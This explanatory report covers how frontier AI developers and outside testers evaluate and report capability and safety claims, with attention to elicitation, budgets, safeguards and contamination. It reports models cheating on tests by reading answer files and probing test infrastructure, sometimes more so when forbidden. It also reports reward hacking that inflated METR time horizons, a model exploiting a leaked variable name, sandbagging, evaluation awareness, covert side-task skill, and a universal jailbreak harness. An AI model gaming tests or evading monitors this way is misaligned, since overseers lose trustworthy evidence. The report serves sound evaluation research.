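# Evidence and Reporting Standards for Capability and Safety Claims about Frontier AI Models

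## Evaluation claims and the documents that make them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model and publish the results, along with their conclusions about what the model can do and whether it is safe enough to release. Evidence and reporting standards address what a developer should disclose about a test and how strong a conclusion the test can support. Some are voluntary checklists and others are law.

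OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, draws a conclusion about safeguards from four biology tests. Of these tests, OpenAI wrote, "none are above the Critical threshold, and we therefore conclude" that Astra does not need the treatment reserved for Critical models and should keep the safeguards for the level below, High. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines both levels. A High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human.

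The table gives Astra's best score on each test. OpenAI also ran some of the tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual refusals, and for those tests the table gives the better of the two scores.

| Test | What the model had to predict | Best score | Provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
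| SHP2 protein function | How single changes to a human protein alter its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | How well bat coronavirus proteins enter cells by way of various mammals' receptors | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve together | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

A reader needs more than these scores to believe the conclusion. OpenAI uses each test as a proxy, reasoning that skill at the prediction might carry over to dangerous design work. None of them involves designing a pathogen. All four concern design, but OpenAI lists four other bottlenecks at this level, including the original idea and the laboratory work. The thresholds are also provisional. For three of the tests, OpenAI said a threshold was difficult to set, and chose one using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside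 experts. The reader also has to trust that the testers got close to the model's best performance. The three newest tests use unpublished data, so outsiders can't rerun them without help from the data's owners.

The conclusion may well be right. Astra fell well short on three of the four tests, and the High safeguards stay in place either way. But a careful reader would be persuaded mostly by the surrounding facts, not the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, covers the model's successor and again has separate sections for the tests behind the High and Critical biological levels. The successor's biology rating stayed at High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

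### Types of document

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In others, people interact with the model. In red-teaming, for instance, specialists try to get dangerous help from it. OpenAI's guide for outside testers, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), uses the broader term "assessment" for a judgement about whether the evidence, which may include more than test scores, supports a claim.

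A model report, which developers call a system card or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model about its tests and safety. The developer's staff write it and mostly report the company's own tests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers seven areas, including cyber attack and the model's own welfare, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house.

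The format dates from 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses and its performance under different conditions. The system cards collected in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) are much longer, averaging about 30,700 words.

In a risk report, a developer argues at greater length how much risk its models pose and why. Anthropic periodically publishes one covering all its models; the August 2026 edition describes the position as of 15 July. Each system card then explains how the new model changes that overall assessment. The full case on safeguards is therefore in the risk report rather than the Mythos 5.1 card, and parts of the public version of the report are redacted. Google DeepMind publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its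 model cards. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report that informed the release decision.

Outside evaluators also write reports. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and gave OpenAI its final findings on 13 November, four days before the model's release. It published its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) on 2 December, about two weeks after the release.

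Unlike all of these, a research paper usually has to pass independent review before it is published. Academics or company researchers submit it to a journal or conference, where independent specialists can ask for changes or reject it. Most model reports never go through this peer review. The developer publishes the report on its own website and can change it afterwards. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in its first four weeks, once to correct results on a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong configuration. Readers can still mistake model reports for research papers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers often present dangerous-capability tests in the style of scientific preprints but frequently omit basic details of method.

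### Types of claim

In its playbook OpenAI sorts the claims that outsiders test into three kinds, and the sorting matters because each needs a different set-up.

A capability claim states that a model can or cannot do a kind of task. Testing the claim requires elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. Much of that effort goes into the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model acts.

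A safeguard claim states how well refusal training, filters and monitors prevent harmful use when under attack. The tester plays the attacker and should be as resourceful as the attackers the developer has in mind.

A comparison states that one model outperforms another. For that, the tester holds tasks, scoring and budget fixed for both.

A test set-up that suits one kind of claim can be wrong for another. Using the same harness for every model makes a comparison fair but may understate what a particular model could do with tools that suit it. Safeguard claims also apply to a configuration more than to a model's name. Within a few weeks, SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different protections. The variants with full production safeguards consistently refused requests for help in evading the checks meant to catch orders for dangerous DNA, but one early variant, which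 ran without the biological classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

OpenAI's scheme leaves out claims about what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its users. The playbook is not meant to settle how outsiders should test for such tendencies.

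All these claims can take a descriptive or a normative form. "The model scored 40%" is descriptive, while "the model is safe enough" is normative because it judges that a result meets a standard. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) counts a claim in a research paper as normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy implications use it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or that safeguards are adequate. Under this rule, the same number can be descriptive or normative. Astra's 0.528 on capsid packaging is descriptive until OpenAI compares it with 0.600 and decides on safeguards. The paper classes a refusal rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, as normative, but this fits its own rule only when somebody cites the rate to support a decision.

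They define a safety claim by its likely use in governance, standards or procurement, whatever the intent behind it. The developer is usually the first to act on such a claim. Once OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, it tightened the controls on its own staff's use of the model and paused work that did not comply. Regulators act on the claims too, and Anthropic makes its threshold findings partly under a framework for complying with Californian and EU law. Buyers and the public rely on the published documents, which Campsie and colleagues found hard to compare because companies test different things and may run even the same benchmark with different tools or settings. McCaslin and colleagues want thorough reporting so that governments and other outsiders can avoid both excessive and insufficient caution. The weightiest claims need it most because, as Vishwarupe and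 colleagues argue, they are the hardest to reproduce.

### Reporting, test design and conclusions

Readers of these documents often fail to distinguish whether a developer reported a test well, whether the test was good, and whether the conclusion follows from it. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM, their checklist for model reports, addresses only the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the interpretation of risk.

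A developer can report an evaluation well even when the test is flawed, and good reporting can reveal the flaw. In one of the biology evaluations in the Astra card, the model had to identify which proteins in sets of five candidates bind to a target. Each set contained exactly one true binder, but the testers did not tell the model this. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had worked it out from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". The company described the flaw, published the scores one last time and retired the test.

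A valuable test can also be reported publicly in too little detail. McCaslin and colleagues cite a controlled trial in which Anthropic measured how far its Claude 4 models help people acquire and plan the use of bioweapons. They write that such trials can be very informative, but that their value may be limited if outsiders cannot scrutinise the method.

Whether a conclusion follows is a separate matter, as two tests reported in September 2026 illustrate. Anthropic and OpenAI, reporting within three days of each other, had each worked with the company Dyno Therapeutics to test how well a model predicts which AAV shells will assemble. Anthropic set its threshold at the performance of ESM-2, an openly available protein model, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded it. OpenAI set its threshold at 0.600, far above the 0.288 that a simple use of ESM-2 achieves on its version of the task, and Astra scored below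 it. The scores are not directly comparable, since OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 labelled examples to learn from and Anthropic gave its model none.

Yet both companies concluded that their model stays below their upper biological level. Anthropic's model had passed the automated tests, which the company called necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic relied on expert red-teamers, who found the model weak at new ideas and poor at strategic judgement. OpenAI bases its stated inference on the test scores, so its conclusion depends much more heavily on where it set the threshold for those scores.

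### Showing presence and showing absence

One verified success is enough to show that a model has an ability. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity draws on such evidence. The company's experts gave the model a web browser's source code, some standard research tools and the goal of compromising the browser, and then only supervised. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that used previously unknown flaws. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Without this second step, the result would have shown only that Astra could break a weakened browser. A single success does not show how reliably the model could repeat the attack.

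Failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than finding it, and how weak depends on the search. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the model has it, each independent attempt has a 5% chance of revealing it, so ten attempts would reveal it with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten fail, the probability that the model has the ability falls, by Bayes' rule, from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 1), or about 37%. Bringing that probability below 5% would take 58 failures in a row.

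This arithmetic accounts only for chance failures. A poor harness can make a model fail no matter how many times the tester repeats the attempt. OpenAI gives the example of a model that never completes a long task in a simple harness but may finish it in one that tracks progress and retries failed actions. The company therefore advises testers to call a result a lower bound if performance is still improving when they reach the limit of their effort.

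OpenAI attached that caveat to its own tests of Astra, which it said "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". The caveat fits poorly with the sentence about the Critical threshold, because a lower bound can show that a model exceeds a threshold but not that it falls short of one.

Claims about behaviour have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. But it also reported that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. That skill makes a clean monitoring record weaker evidence. OpenAI made a similar concession six days after releasing Astra, when it amended its card to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

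The Astra card also reports two cybersecurity findings that might seem contradictory. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware and observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts saw the model break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating-system kernel. The targets may not have been equally well defended, and the test conditions differed. Irregular used sealed environments without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. If Irregular's test had been the only one, readers could easily have mistaken its result for a limit of the model.

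## What was tested, and how hard the testers tried

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has two published scores on the same simulated cyber attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a practice network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports one complete success in ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, reports three in ten. The difference could easily be due to chance, a later version of the model or a different harness, and AISI does not explain it. Readers need to know exactly what the testers ran before they can interpret either number.

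### Model version and reasoning setting

A model's name usually covers several versions. Developers save snapshots, called checkpoints, during training, and outside testers often receive one before the final version exists. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The later one completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second practice network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Someone who saw only the first checkpoint's results, under the name "Mythos Preview", could have concluded that the model could not complete Cooling Tower.

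McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether the tested version is identical to the released one and, if it isn't, to estimate how much their abilities differ. The GPT-5.5 card partly meets this request by disclosing that the two checkpoints SecureBio tested over about a week differ slightly from the released model, and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests.

Using an out-of-date version of a model can also distort a comparison. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) describes how Anthropic compared the scores of its new Claude 3 Opus with those OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since released stronger versions, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan had scores for both. Chan still judged Opus slightly better in actual use.

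The same article shows how differences in prompting can affect comparisons between models. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a broad knowledge test using chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to work through intermediate steps, and compared this with rivals' scores obtained without that technique. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Opus from 1.9 percentage points to 0.4.

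Newer models have a setting for how much they reason. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with extra computation in parallel. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' consensus score of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%. Pro's margin over the experts is tiny, but someone who tested only the standard setting could have concluded that the model falls short of them. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as a good indication of Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter. OpenAI's card for the later GPT-5.6 shows how performance changes with reasoning effort.

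### With and without safeguards

A model may score low on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because it refused to help. Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards, which they call mitigations. Results without safeguards indicate what an attacker could get after bypassing them. Results with safeguards show how much protection the safeguards add and whether they interfere with legitimate use.

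| Score without safeguards | Score with safeguards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model lacks the ability, provided the testers tried hard enough |
| High | Low | The model has the ability, and safety depends on the safeguards |
| High | High | The safeguards do not work on this task |
| Low | High | Something went wrong in testing the unprotected version |

If a developer publishes only a model's score with safeguards on, readers cannot tell whether the model lacks dangerous capabilities or has safeguards that have so far blocked them. In the second case, a new jailbreak (a technique for getting round safeguards) can suddenly give users access to those capabilities.

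The case in the last row looks odd, but it does occur. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that training a model to stop refusing may damage its other abilities. Because a "helpful-only" score is not always the model's best, there is good reason to use the higher of the two scores, as OpenAI did for Astra.

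Reports also need to specify which safeguards were off. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters disabled, but the model could still refuse on its own. It refused often enough on one set of multi-step tasks to limit what SecureBio could conclude. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, each received an additional checkpoint that refused less often. For the hands-on knowledge test, OpenAI also calculated the score the model would get if every refusal counted as a correct answer. This gives an upper limit on how much ability the refusals could have hidden.

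### The form of the question

Even the answer format can hide progress. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 and the older o1 had both scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Judged by those scores alone, o3 was no better at virology than o1.

OpenAI tested o3 and o1 on a version of the benchmark in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify all the correct answers and no others. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compare the two pairs of scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

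On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time if there is a single answer, but only about 3% of the time if any combination of options could be correct, because there are then 31 possible answers. The single-answer version also gives more credit for partial knowledge. A model that recognises one true statement gets full credit even if it has no idea about the other four, so it can score as well as a model that understands all five. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been the point at which the single-answer version stopped distinguishing between good models.

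They offer this only as a possibility, and the format may not account for the whole nine-point gap. OpenAI used an early edition of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio ran the later tests itself. OpenAI disclosed that it used the single-answer version, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method at the time. But OpenAI did not warn readers how that choice might affect the result. It did give a clear explanation for another biology test in the same report, which it had changed from multiple choice to written answers.

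### Harness and tools

A model can fail a long task because it loses track of its own work. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a cyber attack with dozens of steps soon produces more than that. Some harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary so the model can continue. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performs better on the company's own simulated networks with compaction. If a report doesn't describe the harness, readers may mistake a memory problem for a lack of hacking skill.

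The effect extends beyond memory and OpenAI's models. OpenAI's playbook cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, on which switching to the Claude Code harness changed both the scores and the cost. Tools also matter, because a model tested without web access or a code interpreter may fail at something that an ordinary user's version could do.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to list the prompts, tools and harness for each test. To get full marks, developers must also give details such as the resource limits and how the testers designed the prompts. None of the three 2025 model reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave full details of this kind.

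### Attempts and feedback

An unreliable model can appear reliable when it gets several attempts at each task. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 66.7% with one attempt per task (pass@1). With five attempts, it solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once (pass@5).

OpenAI's own cyber range test is more generous still, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, or 93%. A model that succeeds in only 10% of trials would have about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of passing a scenario, so a 93% pass rate is not evidence of near-perfect reliability. For its own long scenarios, Irregular reported both the number GPT-5.5 solved (7 of 11) and the model's average success rate (26%).

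Which figure matters depends on the attacker. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, while one who would be caught after a failed attempt needs reliability. OpenAI gives this need for reliability as one reason for using pass@1 on another test, in which the model attacks web applications.

Feedback between attempts can also affect the score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI-led study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit many answers to the same question. In one condition the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other only a neutral acknowledgement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the extra submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, feedback made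 no statistically significant difference.

This kind of feedback is realistic when the user can check an answer, such as by running code. It is less realistic for open-ended expert advice, where an error may go unnoticed until much later. Even the results without feedback somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

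### Budget

Testers usually limit how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model may use on each attempt. According to OpenAI's playbook, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens on AISI's cyber range improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest limit. AISI expects results to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

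The pattern does not hold for every model. McFadyen and colleagues looked at five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further. The newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

A low token limit can make a model fail a task it could otherwise complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Attackers can afford budgets of this size. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and the average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10.

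Outside cybersecurity, the gains vary greatly. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published budgets with much larger ones on five other benchmarks, averaging over six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
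| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These numbers depend heavily on the starting budget. AISI also reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, which start from the top of the range that published evaluations already use. HealthBench scores, however, barely changed even when the budget grew more than 600-fold, so a large budget does not guarantee a higher score.

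A score that is still rising with budget is only a lower bound, because attempts that run out of tokens count as failures even if they would have succeeded later. To judge how much might be missing, McFadyen and colleagues estimate the slope at the end of the curve. If y(B) is the score at the largest budget B, the slope is

[y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. They treat anything below 1 as weak remaining growth. A model that scored 37% at half the budget and 40% at the full budget would have a slope of 3 / 0.301, or about 10, so its 40% would say little about its limit.

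A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for that harness, and a cap on the number of steps can also flatten it. It helps to know why the failed attempts ended. On TerminalBench, about a third of the attempts without feedback ended because the model ran out of tokens, which suggests that the budget was holding it back. On HealthBench, every such attempt ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, so more tokens would probably not have helped.

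### Matching the set-up to the claim

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook specifies what set-up testers should use and what they should report for each of its three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Recommended set-up | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do this kind of task | The strongest credible one, with the harness, tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, budget, cost and time, and why the set-up is a fair proxy for the claimed ability |
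| One system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared set-up, its cost and its known limitations |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker, within a defined budget | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |

Testers may need a deliberately weak set-up to compare models, as AISI's work on time horizons shows. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, here 80%. Length is measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, although it knows this understates their ability. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

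The same figure would be badly misleading as a measure of what a model can do. AISI estimates that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. The limit also affects the comparison between models. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so progress over the past year looks about 60% steeper at the higher limit. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at the same token budget, over a wide range of budgets.

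When testers evaluate safeguards, their effort goes into attacking them. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that works on many requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically throughout a conversation. The harness obtained prohibited content for all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. A test with only simple prompts would have supported only the claim that the safeguards resist simple prompts.

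OpenAI has an interest in these recommendations, since it is advising outsiders on how to test its products. It asks capability testers to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, and suggests an open-source version of Codex as a common harness for comparing coding agents. Codex may suit OpenAI's models best, so comparisons using it may not be neutral. However, OpenAI's central advice is to draw out the strongest credible performance, which will tend to make its models look more dangerous as well as more capable. AISI's experiments independently support that advice.

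### The case against maximum elicitation

Testers can also try too hard. A model with 100 million tokens, a custom harness and instant feedback may achieve things that few real attackers could get from it. OpenAI's playbook warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe a problem is. That point suits developers, but it is fair. McFadyen and colleagues similarly treat low-budget results as informative about attackers with few resources, and high-budget results as informative about well-funded ones.

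Irregular has proposed connecting tests to realistic attackers by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and 5% of attempts succeed, a success costs $200 on average, which many criminals could afford. The measure also shows when extra budget stops helping, because beyond some point the money mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. It leaves out the expertise needed to build the harness and the risk that a failed attempt alerts the victim.

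The seriousness of the objection depends on what the developer wants to conclude. A claim that a model cannot do something is stronger if the model failed under generous conditions. To rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave it a large budget and automated checks on its progress, and the model still produced no working exploit of critical severity against software in standard configurations. But a success under those conditions would not have shown that a novice with a normal account could do the same.

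AISI notes that as the price per token falls, more people will be able to afford token budgets that are prohibitive today. A developer that tests only what a typical attacker can afford at release may therefore need to repeat the test while the model is still in use.

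## Checking that a score measures what it is said to measure

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, and researchers often treat a high score on it as evidence of mathematical reasoning. A model might earn that score by reasoning, but it might also have memorised the problems or learned to recognise a few common types. The score alone shows only that the model answered these questions correctly. Whether it also measures reasoning is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

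The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as intelligence directly, so they infer it from answers to questions. One way to check the inference is to change something that should make no difference. Swapping the names in an arithmetic problem, for example, should not affect the score of a model that can reason, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which such changes shifted scores drastically.

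### How well benchmarks define and sample their subject

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how benchmark designers deal with this problem. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for papers about benchmarks and language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522, and 29 experts went through those by hand and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its designers' claims.

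Many of those questions call for judgement, so the percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, the average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, because the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is a typical case, so two developers can publish harmlessness scores that measure different things.

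The choice of tasks was often weak too. In 12.3% of the papers, the designers relied entirely on convenience sampling, using whatever questions were readily available, and in another 27.0% they relied on it in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Because the examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, a model's AIME score will not predict its performance with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

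Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measures what it is said to measure.

The review covers academic benchmarks. Developers' private tests for dangerous abilities may be better or worse, but the review's advice applies to them too. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and a model may give the right answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately, or allowing retries, to distinguish formatting errors from wrong answers.

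### Estimating an ability from many benchmarks

Even if each benchmark is flawed, a combination of them might be informative. Kearns, a co-author of the review, pursued this idea in his master's thesis.

Psychologists combine tests using latent factor models, which explain scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. If people who do well on one algebra test also do well on others, a shared mathematical ability may explain the pattern. Kearns argues that with language models, this method mostly picks up differences in size, because larger models do better at almost everything. Scaling laws, an alternative from computer science, predict performance from a model's size or from a summary of its other scores. But the versions Kearns examined don't account for measurement error, so they treat a benchmark's quirks as part of the model's ability.

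His "structured capabilities model" combines the two. In it, size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some error. He fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. It did better than the latent factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

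This is a promising way to study benchmarks, but it would be hard to apply to a single model report. It needs scores for many models on the same tests, along with the models' sizes, which the leading developers rarely disclose. There is also a problem with Kearns's appeal to the law of large numbers, by which errors average out over many measurements. This works only if the errors point in different directions. If a model saw the answers to most public mathematics benchmarks during training, all its scores would be too high and averaging them wouldn't help.

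### Distortions and the checks for them

A well-designed test can still produce a misleading score on a particular run. In its playbook for outside testers, OpenAI names five hazards and also asks testers to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The table builds on that advice. Errors by the judge can raise or lower a score, and they belong with the statistics of scoring.

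| Distortion | Usual effect | What a report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Raises the score | Whether the tasks are private or new, and whether the model can reproduce their details from memory |
| Reward hacking | Raises the score | How testers looked for it, how many successes they disqualified and why, and how far the result depends on that |
| Broken questions | Usually lowers the score, but raises it if the flaw exposes the answer | How testers checked the tasks, and which ones they repaired or removed |
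| Refusals | Lower a capability score | How many attempts the model refused, and how testers scored them |
| Sandbagging | Lowers a capability score | Results with and without a reason to underperform |
| Evaluation awareness | Can make behaviour look safer than it is, or lead to sandbagging | How often signs of it appeared, under which conditions, and how testers detected them |

### Contamination

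A contaminated score reflects memory or search instead of the problem-solving the test should measure. Public and reused benchmarks are the most at risk of contamination, and 42.6% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reused some data from earlier ones.

Even slight contamination matters when the leading models' scores are close together, because a few leaked questions could account for the whole gap between first and second place. Close scores are common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks which found that 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that they barely separate the best models. The share was only somewhat lower among newer benchmarks, at 42.9% for those under two years old compared with 54.5% for those more than five years old.

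OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. LiveBench, a public benchmark, draws its questions from recent sources. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, keeps its test items private. Keeping questions private makes it harder for outsiders to find other faults in them, so a developer that relies on private tests should describe the tasks in more detail.

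A model with web access can look up the answers during a test, so keeping the questions out of its training data is no longer enough. Testers also have to read the transcripts to find out whether the model looked up the answers.

### Reward hacking

A model that scores well through a shortcut, without doing the intended task, is reward hacking, which many testers call cheating. Cheating can account for a large part of a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. The models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the web for published solutions, and some read the answer files directly from the test infrastructure. Cheating inflated individual models' scores by up to five times. An earlier audit had found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs,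 compared with 37.1% in Dreadnode's.

The strictest instructions against cheating, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure, cut the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under instructions intended to stop them. The models also shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. A developer therefore still needs the audit even if its prompt forbids shortcuts.

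The choice of how to score these runs has a large effect on one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long a skilled person takes on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. With t as the human time, the curve has the form

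p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the predicted chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. With h at 2 hours and β at 1, for instance, the curve predicts success in 20% of attempts at an 8-hour task.

For a strong model, the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. There are few of them, so a handful of false successes can change the estimate a lot. For example, the raw results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 implied a horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped crediting those.

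Neither number can be interpreted without knowing how cheating runs were counted. METR normally counts them as failures. This may be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Excluding these runs avoids this problem but can remove most of the evidence on the hardest tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model for a different skill from the one being measured. When METR (2026) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it published the results under all three rules.

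| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

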